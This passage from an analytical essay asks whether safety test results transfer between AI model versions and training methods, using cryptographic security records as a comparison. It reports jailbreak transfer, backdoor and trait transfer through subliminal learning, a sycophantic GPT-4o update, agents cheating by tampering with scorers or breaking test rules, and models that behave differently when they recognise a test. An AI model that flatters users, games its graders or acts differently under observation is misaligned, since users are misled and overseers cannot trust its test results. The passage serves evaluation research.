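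A downloadable model that scores about the same as a closed one may still be a poor stand-in for it, because the two may come from different companies, data and training methods. Downloaded weights also lack the filters and monitoring that surround a hosted model. Ten years of work on gpt-oss-120b would produce a detailed record of that model, but how much testers could learn from it about the OpenAI models then in use would depend on what those models still had in common with gpt-oss-120b.

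## What carries over from one model to the next

A new model may share nearly everything with its predecessor, or little more than the same developer. Researchers have compared models across much of that range. How much of the old evidence still holds depends on what the two models share and on what the testers measured.

### The same training with a different seed

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the data. Two models that differ only in their seeds have more in common than most successive releases do, so one might expect a test of either model to be a good test of both.

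In image recognition, test results for one model do not always carry over to another trained the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a model on a standard collection of photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

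D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. They found this problem in ten versions of a model that looks for eye disease in retinal scans. The versions varied more on images from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test, although there were only 287 such images.

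Language models show a similar pattern. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three base models trained on each of 25 collections of pre-training data, with only the seed differing among the three. They made two safety-trained versions of each base model, changing only the order of the training examples, for a total of 150 models. They then tested each model on about 3,200 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with a harmful request, sampling 20 answers to each prompt. For every pair of models, they compared how often the two failed to refuse.

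| What the two models share, besides the safety training | Correlation across prompts | Success of one model's most effective tenth of prompts on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 99% as often |
| Pre-training data only | 0.811 | 93% as often |
| Neither | 0.779 | 92% as often |

One model's weaknesses predict another's almost perfectly when the two share a base model, and less accurately when they share only data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, compared with 27% of pairs that shared only data. Even in the data-only pairs, the prompts that worked best on one model worked nearly as often on the other. A tester who reused old attacks on the second model would find that they still worked, but would often be wrong about which was most effective.

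The pre-training data accounted for about 49% of the variation in a model's overall failure rate, the particular pre-training run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%, all with wide margins of error. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) likewise reports that models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds sometimes differed substantially in harmfulness.

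Chang and colleagues also repeated one pre-training run with the same seed on different hardware. The repeats were barely more similar to the original than runs with a new seed were. Anyone can rebuild AES exactly from its specification, but a developer that reuses its own training recipe unchanged may get a model with different weaknesses.

All these language models had at most a billion weights, and frontier models may be more consistent. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while the smallest never did. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of sharing a base model was slightly smaller at a billion weights than at 300 million. Even so, an occasional run may be unlike the others. In *PolyPythias*, van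 der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) identified such outliers among 50 runs of even smaller models.

### An update under the same name

Developers usually change more than the random seed between versions. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during its first year, and each involved new post-training. People who used GPT-4o throughout that year therefore used several sets of weights under one name.

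One of these updates made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and the launch process had no test for it. OpenAI went ahead because the trial users had responded well.

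The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The previous version's more balanced behaviour was thus poor evidence about its successor. Test results for the individual changes did not carry over to the finished update either. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company thinks several together may have made the model sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

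This bad ChatGPT update shows that a developer can keep a model's name, change only its later training, and lose a good trait that nobody had thought to measure. We can't infer from one bad update how often updates go wrong, and this fault was easy to notice because millions of people talk to ChatGPT.

### Traits that pass through a shared base model

Faults can also pass from one model to another through training data. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the experimenters told a "teacher" model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal,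 the student sometimes chose cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a small open model, but generally not when teacher and student came from different base models.

Their explanation, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, depends on both models starting from the same weights. The simplest case needs only a short calculation. Suppose both models start from weights *θ*, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, using squared error, changes the student's weights by

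*η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ,

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is *η*|*J*Δ|², which cannot be negative. Training on the teacher's outputs therefore never pushes the student away from the teacher's change, and usually pulls it closer, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J* and the teacher is no longer a small step away, so the guarantee disappears.

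Tang and colleagues tested which parts of a shared origin matter, using the small open models Pythia and OLMo. They trained teachers to favour an animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. They counted a run as showing transfer if the student named the animal with higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
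|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was more common than chance would explain, so a shared base model is not strictly necessary, but the effect was far stronger within a single model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), however, reports no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. Across three animals, the largest rise above a student's original rate was 1.3 points, and most rates fell.

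*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. That claim seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues also produced transfer by training all the weights of a small Pythia model.

Traits other than a harmless fondness for cats can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned to count letters accurately, and students trained on its answers to unrelated questions also got better at it. A student from a different model family gained almost nothing, scoring 9.5% against its control's 9.3%. The paper also reports that students picked up backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

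A developer that uses an old model to help train its successor could therefore pass on a fault that nobody would find by reading the training text, especially if the two models share a base. The fault may still be detectable in the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that identifies acquired traits from how fine-tuning changed the student, without access to the training data, though outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

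### Different models from one developer

Outsiders can measure how similarly two of a developer's models behave, even when they cannot tell which parts the models share. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats when it exploits a loophole instead of doing the job, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant.

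Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anyone who judged either model by the other would have been badly wrong, even though Gray Swan's report on Neon is dated only about 11 weeks after the release of 3.8 Flash. But the models differ in more than their generation. Flash is Google's fast, low-cost line, and 3.8 Flash was its third release in six weeks, according to Zeeb (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*. The gap could reflect the model's size, its training, or both. Even within the Gemini 4 generation, the rates ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%.

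Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, from different tiers of one generation, cheated in 0.8% and 1.1% of runs. Sharing a developer therefore doesn't reliably predict how similar two models will be.

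A good result for one behaviour is also weak evidence about another. The newest Gemini models cheated more often than OpenAI's best models, yet they were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

In other tests, the rate of cheating hardly changed between releases. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked models to break into computer systems within set limits. It counted as cheating any action that the rules prohibited or that went outside the scope of the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for three successive OpenAI generations, with 475 runs each: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs are independent, chance alone could easily produce differences of this size.

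Cheating looks much more like a flaw shared across the three releases than one that arose independently in each. Someone who found it in GPT-5.4 would have been right to look for it in both successors. UK AISI's automated monitor can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher.

Models from the same family also seem to cheat in similar ways. GPT-5 models mostly attacked systems outside the task or searched the internet for answers, while Claude models mostly got around the restrictions of the test environment, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI attributes much of a model's tendency to cheat to its specific training techniques, not only to its ability. If so, changing those techniques could remove a fault that had persisted for several releases, or introduce one that earlier models didn't have.

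### When a model recognises the test

The comparisons so far rely on a test result meaning the same thing for each model. It may not if one model recognises tests more often than another and behaves differently when it does.

There is some evidence that a model's beliefs about its situation affect what it does. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's willingness to game a task depended on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability. Models also sometimes mention being tested, as Claude Opus 4 did in some of its written reasoning in *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*. A March 2026 Anthropic report, cited in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), describes the same habit in Opus 4.6. The Opus 4 work used a programming task and the Opus 4.6 work used BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, so comparing them cannot show whether test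 recognition became more common between those generations.

Any increase in how often models recognise tests would make scores hard to compare from one model to the next. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *u* of cases when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises a fraction *r* of tests, testers will measure a rate of *u*(1 − *r*), which falls as *r* rises even if *u* stays the same.

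| | Recognises the test | Misbehaves otherwise | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Successor A | 60% | 10% | 4% |
| Successor B | 60% | 20% | 8% |

Successor A seems to have halved the old model's rate, but it behaves the same outside recognised tests. Successor B seems unchanged, but it behaves twice as badly. Testers could tell these cases apart only if they knew *r*. Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives an incomplete estimate of *r*, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

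The bias could also go the other way, making a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. A model might cheat more in an obvious test because it treats the exercise as a puzzle in which nobody can get hurt. Testers can check the direction of the bias by making a test more realistic, or by telling the model that it is or isn't being tested, and seeing whether the cheating rate rises or falls. They need to repeat the check for each new model, because the old model's result may not carry over.

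### Why a flaw is stronger evidence than a clean result

Once testers have found a flaw in one model, they know what to look for in the next. They learn much less about the next model from a clean result, because the test may have missed a flaw or the developer may have introduced a new one since.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the old model has a 20% chance of having a particular flaw, and a test finds the flaw half the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. The new model has a 70% chance of having the flaw if the old model has it, and a 10% chance if the old model doesn't.

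| Result for the old model | Chance that the new model has the flaw |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 22% |
| Flaw found | 70% |
| No flaw found | 17% |
| No flaw found by a perfect test | 10% |

Finding the flaw in the old model more than triples the estimated chance that the new model has it, while a clean result lowers that estimate by only about a quarter. Better testing of the old model cannot bring the estimate below 10%, because the remaining risk comes from changes the developer made afterwards.

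Clean results also often cover less than they appear to. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, checked whether models had solved 40 security tasks by finding the answers online. It found three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3, but none for Claude Opus 4 or several other models. UK AISI later used different tasks and a broader definition of cheating, and found cheating in every model it examined, including Claude Opus 4.7. These results are compatible because a model that never looks up answers online can still cheat in other ways.

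More capable models are also given harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. Its explanation is that post-training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. A model's clean record on easier tasks may therefore not apply to a successor that is given harder ones, even if the two models have identical tendencies.

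The asymmetry, however, depends on flaws being fairly uncommon and tests being imperfect. If the old model had a 90% chance of having the flaw and the test caught 95% of flaws, a clean result would cut the chance that the new model has it from 64% to 29%, while a finding would raise it only to 70%. Cheating may be like this, since UK AISI found it in every model it tested. A convincing clean result would then be more informative than another case of cheating, although 29% is still a substantial risk.

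A known flaw may also disappear. Developers try to fix reported faults, which may be one reason Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5. Testers therefore have to rerun old attacks on each new model rather than assume they still work. They should vary the attacks as well, in case the developer trained the model only to pass the original versions.

Old attacks take little work to rerun, so those found on a short-lived model can still help its successor's testers. A finding that an attack failed carries over well only when very little has changed between the models. In Chang and colleagues' closest pairs, the models shared a base model and differed only in the order of their safety examples, so a prompt that one model refused was very likely to fail on the other. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the rewards that shaped the model's behaviour but kept the product's name, so users could not tell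 from the name that the model had changed.

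## Whether a training method can earn a record

A developer may replace a model within months but keep using much the same method to train its successors. If evidence about a model could also count as evidence about its training method, each new model would start with a record. Similarly, the designers of a new cipher can often prove that breaking it would require solving a problem that people have attacked for years.

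### How a new cipher inherits an old record

Cryptographers call such a proof a security reduction. ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for key exchange, has one based on learning with errors (LWE), a problem Oded Regev introduced in 2005. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) explains that the attacker sees random, slightly noisy equations in some secret numbers and has to recover those numbers.

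The noise makes the problem hard. Suppose the secret is *x* = 3, *y* = 5, and all arithmetic wraps around at 17, as hours wrap around at 12. The equation 4*x* + 7*y* should equal 13, but the attacker sees 14. The equation 2*x* + 9*y* should equal 0, but the attacker sees 16, which is one too low. The usual way to eliminate *x* is to double the second equation and subtract it from the first. This gives 6*y* = 16 instead of 6*y* = 13, so errors of 1 have grown to 3. Solving for *y* then gives 14 instead of 5. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors grow too large for this method to recover the secret.

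Noisy equations can also hide a message. The recipient publishes a set of them as a public key and keeps the solution secret. To send a 0, the sender combines the published equations into a new one that is approximately correct. To send a 1, the sender makes the new equation wrong by about half the range of possible values, or about 1,665 out of 3,329 in ML-KEM. The recipient knows the solution and can therefore tell a slightly wrong equation from a very wrong one.

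ML-KEM uses a structured version of the problem, Module-LWE. The reduction starts from a hypothetical program that breaks the encryption, and shows that the same program would solve Module-LWE:

1. Suppose the program can tell encryptions of two messages apart more than half the time.
2. Replace the public key with random numbers. If the program's success rate falls, it can distinguish noisy equations from random numbers, which is one form of the Module-LWE problem.
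3. Replace the numbers in the encrypted message with random ones too. They are also noisy equations, with the sender's own random choices as the secret. If the success rate falls here, the program has again distinguished noisy equations from random numbers.
4. Everything the program sees is now random, so it can only guess, and it is right exactly half the time.

The program started above one half and ended at one half, so its success rate must have fallen at step 2 or step 3. If nobody can distinguish noisy equations from random numbers with an advantage greater than *d*, nobody can beat guessing by more than about 2*d*.

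This argument covers attackers who only eavesdrop. ML-KEM's designers then apply a standard conversion that protects against attackers who send altered messages and watch the response. The design team's specification (CRYSTALS, 2021) describes this two-stage construction.

LWE has its own reduction. *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013) proves that solving random LWE problems is at least as hard as solving standard lattice problems in their hardest cases. Regev's earlier proof needed a quantum computer to turn an LWE solution into a lattice solution. When NIST published ML-KEM in 2024, people had been working on LWE for 19 years, and their attacks on it had indirectly tested ML-KEM before it existed.

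### What the older record leaves out

A reduction supports a cipher's security only if its proof applies to the actual design. During NIST's contest, D'Anvers (2018) read the public proof and pointed out a problem with the third step above in *OFFICIAL COMMENT*. The original design rounded the public key to make it shorter, so the numbers were not spread as evenly as the proof assumed, and the proof did not quite apply. Nobody had broken the cipher, but the designers removed the rounding in the next version.

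The proof also does not establish how large the keys should be. NIST describes it as asymptotic, meaning it concerns what happens as the problem grows, and says it relies on a heuristic model that treats hash functions as perfectly random. NIST instead estimated the strength of the actual key sizes from the best known attacks. According to PQShield (2026), a security company that evaluated ML-KEM, the reduction is tight for ordinary attackers but looser for quantum ones, so against quantum attackers the cipher could be weaker than the problem behind it by a larger margin.

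The largest gap comes from ML-KEM's structure. An ordinary LWE problem of the size used in the smallest version of ML-KEM would need a 512 × 512 grid of random numbers, or 262,144 in all. ML-KEM builds its grid from four polynomials with 256 coefficients each, so it needs only 1,024. This makes ML-KEM much faster, but it also gives attackers regularities that ordinary LWE doesn't have. Years of failed attacks on ordinary LWE aren't evidence that attacks using those regularities would fail.

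For a long time the difference between structured and unstructured lattices seemed not to matter. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 exploits this structure, which the designers had added. The algorithm is far too slow to threaten the standards, and CIRG reports no corresponding improvement against unstructured lattices, so the older record held for the problem it covered.

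Some designs inherit even less evidence from earlier work. SIKE relied on a problem from 2011 and HAWK on a lattice problem other than LWE, so LWE's record of withstanding attacks was not evidence that either was secure.

A training method can play the same role only if something connects it to every model it produces. Without that connection, success with ten models is only a statistical record, from which it is hard to predict whether the eleventh will succeed. Three methods that have been public for years show how strong the connection can be.

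### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Martín Abadi and colleagues, in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), showed how to train neural networks with this guarantee. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two data sets that differ in one example. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of models that it might produce,

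Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

Adding or removing one example can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^*ε*, apart from a small allowance *δ*, so someone who studies the finished model learns little about whether that example was in the data.

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. In ordinary training, each step follows the average of the gradients for a batch of examples, where an example's gradient is the change in the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on it. Abadi and colleagues altered the step in two ways:

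1. They shrink any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed limit *C*.
2. They add the gradients together and add random noise, with a standard deviation of *σC*, before averaging.

The first change limits how far any one example, however unusual, can shift the sum to at most *C*. The second adds noise to hide a shift of that size. How well the noise hides it depends on *σ*, not on the data or what the network has learned. Each step loses a little privacy, so the paper also introduces a way to add up the total privacy loss over thousands of steps. Nothing anyone does with the finished weights can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the data.

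The guarantee holds for every model trained correctly because it is a property of the training procedure. Its definition compares probabilities over everything the procedure might produce, so nobody could confirm it by examining one finished model.

The guarantee has a price. On a standard set of handwritten digits, where the same network reached 98.3% without privacy, Abadi and colleagues reported these results with *δ* at one in 100,000:

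| *ε* | Most that one example can multiply a probability by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 90% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |

The proof also works for much larger models. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that it trained from scratch with *ε* of at most 2. Google said that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The developer of a frontier model is unlikely to accept that loss of usefulness.

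VaultGemma's guarantee is also narrow. It covers any one sequence of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. If a secret appears in ten sequences, the limits multiply to e^20, or about 485 million, which is no protection in practice. Differential privacy has nothing to do with whether a model deceives its users or helps someone build a weapon.

A correct proof does not ensure correct code. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited another group's open-source implementation of a variant of the method. They trained many models with and without one chosen example and checked how reliably they could tell the two groups apart. The code's stated *ε* was 0.21, but the models were so easy to distinguish that the true value had to be above 2.79. They were 99.99999999% confident that the implementation broke its guarantee. The code was adding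 too little noise for the influence one example could have.

The error did not damage the method's record, much as a badly written AES program does not damage the record of AES. But the auditors could find it only because the code was public and the models were small enough to train thousands of times. Researchers later devised audits that need only one training run because they insert many test examples at once, but these usually detect less. An outsider cannot perform either kind of audit on a model whose training they cannot influence.

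### Adversarial training

A tiny change to the pixels of a photograph, too small for a person to notice, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), trained classifiers on the most damaging changes they could find, within a fixed limit. In symbols, they sought weights *θ* that minimise

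E[max *L*(*θ*, *x* + *Δ*, *y*)],

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *L* the classifier's error, and the maximum runs over every permitted change *Δ*. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, they let each pixel value change by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Their classifier labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried.

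Unlike differential privacy, this method comes with no proof. The formula is defined in terms of the worst possible change, but the training program can only search for that change, and a better search might find a worse one. The method does have a record of people trying to find worse changes.

That record began well. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine recently published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven appeared strong because of an effect that made them harder to test without making them harder to fool. The researchers overcame six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defences without the effect, and they measured its accuracy at 47%, close to the original figure. In 2020, a stronger standard set of tests put Mądry's classifier at about 44%, less than two percentage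 points below the robustness claimed for it about three years earlier. Most defences from the same period had failed by then.

Researchers have since improved on the method with larger networks and more training images. *MeanSparse* (2024) raised the best published score on the same task from 73.71% to 75.28%. The best score has risen by an average of about four points a year since Mądry's result, on a test where the permitted changes hardly affect a human's answer. Also in 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues projected from the trend that robustness would level off at about 90% even with far more computing power.

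Adversarial training is probably the closest thing in machine learning to a cipher with a long public record. Its procedure is public, the limit on how much an attacker may change the pixels has stayed the same for years, and anyone can train a classifier and test it. However, only a claim of partial robustness has held up. Someone who applies the method to a new task can expect it to help, but has to measure how much. The record also does not cover larger changes to the pixels or other kinds of change, such as rotating the image.

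### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) matters much more to current language models. People choose the better of two answers, many times over. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point.

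The method directly aims at answers that people prefer, which may not be true or safe. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that five assistants from three developers tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. They also found that, in the comparisons used in training, agreeing with the user's views made an answer more likely to be chosen.

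This flaw has reappeared in later generations. It was most visible in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which had added a reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI then worked on the problem, and its GPT-5 system card, published that August, reports that a sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. But in October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. As long as developers train on judgements like these, they will have to counteract the pressure towards sycophancy in each new model.

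Cheating on tasks is the clearest recurring flaw in the 2026 evidence. UK AISI found it at similar rates in three successive generations of OpenAI models. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program scores, and a model can learn to exploit the program, so human raters are probably not the main cause. The two flaws still have a similar origin, because in both cases the training rewards a measurable substitute for what the developer wants.

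So RLHF does have a record that carries over between models and companies, but it is mostly a record of weaknesses. Testers know from it to look for sycophancy in any model trained on human preferences, but it gives them no reason to expect that a new model will be free of sycophancy.

Switching to a related method may not help much. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods for making AI behave as intended against seven conditions under which they might fail. RLHF is vulnerable to five of these conditions. Two related methods are vulnerable to the same five and one more. One replaces the human judges with an AI that follows written principles, and the other has a weaker system supervise the training of a stronger one.

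All three methods start from a pre-trained model and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. They could therefore all fail if a model learned to fake good behaviour early in training, or if it behaved well on the training examples but badly elsewhere.

Shared weaknesses undermine the common strategy of stacking safeguards. Dung and Mai calculate that ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If the safeguards always fail together, the risk is still 10%. Even partial overlap greatly increases the risk. Suppose three safeguards each fail in 10% of cases, and a common cause defeats all three in 8% of cases. The chance that all three fail is then about 8%, compared with 0.1% if they were independent.

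The comparison is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Some entries list a failure because there is no evidence that the method would prevent it, not because anyone has observed it. Two of the methods with the fewest listed weaknesses also have little record of use. One would build models without goals of their own, and the other would train models through human-guided breakdowns of each task. Both are expensive departures from current practice. The first was still a proposal, and Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained with the second. The methods' short lists of known failures may partly reflect how little anyone has used them.

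### How fast methods change

These methods last a long time in name, but the details that developers fill in change much faster. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced adversarial training in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and Mądry and colleagues strengthened it three years later. Abadi's version of private training dates from 2016, and RLHF for neural networks from 2017.

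*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), estimates how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale, and used families of models with the same training recipe to estimate how much ability comes from computing power alone. They attributed the rest to better recipes, including better data. Their central estimate is that the computing power required falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

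The sixfold figure can be used to estimate roughly how much extra computing power a developer would need if it froze its training method. Over the 75 days that typically separate Anthropic's main releases, better methods reduce the computing power needed by about 30%. If a developer froze its whole recipe for 41 months, as long as AES was under review, it would need about 450 times as much computing power as its competitors to match them. That factor is over 600,000 at the top of the range, while at the bottom the developer would need no extra computing power. The pace may since have increased. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment by METR that ability at the frontier was recently advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing more of the research.

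A single change of method can also spread quickly through the industry. In late 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues note that every model to set a new high on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the pace of progress almost doubled from April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning were becoming more common.

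Much of the change happens in post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The index scores come from differing test set-ups, so small differences may not mean much. Still, a tester who knew only that the base model had barely changed would have missed much of what was new.

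A developer doesn't have to keep everything fixed, however. The proof behind differentially private training depends on the limit on each gradient's size, the noise and the sampling of examples, so engineers can change the network's design, the data or the chips and keep the guarantee. Researchers could likewise fix only the parts of a recipe that another safety property depended on and improve the rest, but nobody yet knows which parts matter for honesty or obedience.

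### What outsiders can see

Anyone can read the full ML-KEM standard. When NIST found an issue in the text in November 2025, it posted a public notice listing corrections. NIST has also committed to re-evaluating the standard every five years.

Developers rarely publish the full training method for a frontier model. Ho and colleagues needed families of models with a shared training method and known computing power, and found enough data for only three, all versions of Meta's downloadable Llama. Their estimates of yearly improvement ranged from fourfold with one family to twentyfold with another. Much of the uncertainty about how fast methods change thus comes from how little developers publish about them.

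Even evaluators with privileged access cannot pass on everything they learn. Anthropic gave METR enough access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did not want confidential details to speed up other companies' work. That concern is serious, since a published recipe might speed up the whole field. Cryptographers face less of a conflict, because publishing a cipher does not make anyone's attacks more powerful.

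The secrecy is partial. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published how their pre-training loss fell over time, though Kaplan acknowledges that companies rarely share such data. The makers of OLMo and Pythia have released their data and code as well as the weights. Outsiders can study those recipes in full, but the models are much smaller than frontier ones, and a method may work differently at the two sizes. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of four in one 100,000 times larger. A method's safety properties could also improve or worsen with scale.

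### Four conditions for a record

These cases suggest what a method needs before evidence about it can accumulate.

To earn a record, a training method needs a fixed public specification, or critics will not know whether they are all studying the same method. "RLHF" names a broad approach, and OpenAI could add a new reward to GPT-4o's training and still be using RLHF. The specification can let some parts vary, as long as it fixes the ones that matter.

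To earn a record, a training method needs a stated property precise enough that everyone can recognise a failure. Tramèr and colleagues could refute a claim about *ε* because *ε* is a number. Almost no result could refute a claim that a method makes models "more helpful and harmless".

A training method can earn a record only if independent groups can reproduce it. This is easy with a cipher, because NIST publishes example inputs and outputs that anyone can check a program against. A training method has no single right output, because a different seed produces a different model. Independent groups therefore have to train enough models to see how much the property being tested varies, which is affordable for image classifiers but not for frontier models.

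Finally, there must be a reason to expect the property to hold at larger scales, since developers will apply the method to models larger and more capable than any in the record.

| | Fixed public specification | Stated property | Independent reproduction | Reason to survive greater scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Yes | Yes | Yes | A reduction, plus estimates from known attacks |
| Differentially private training | Yes | Yes, but narrow | Yes, on small models | A proof that does not depend on size |
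| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes, but only partly achieved | Yes | A measured trend, with no proof |
| RLHF in frontier models | No | No | No | None, and some reason to expect the opposite |

RLHF may not scale to more capable models because it depends on human judges. Dung and Mai argue that people cannot give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own abilities, so the method should become less effective as models become more capable. If so, even a long record with today's models would be a poor guide to how well the method will work on later ones.

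The effects of scale are hard to predict for ciphers too. Cryptographers had a public proof and years of study, but until the November attack they overestimated how much protection larger structured components would give against a quantum computer.

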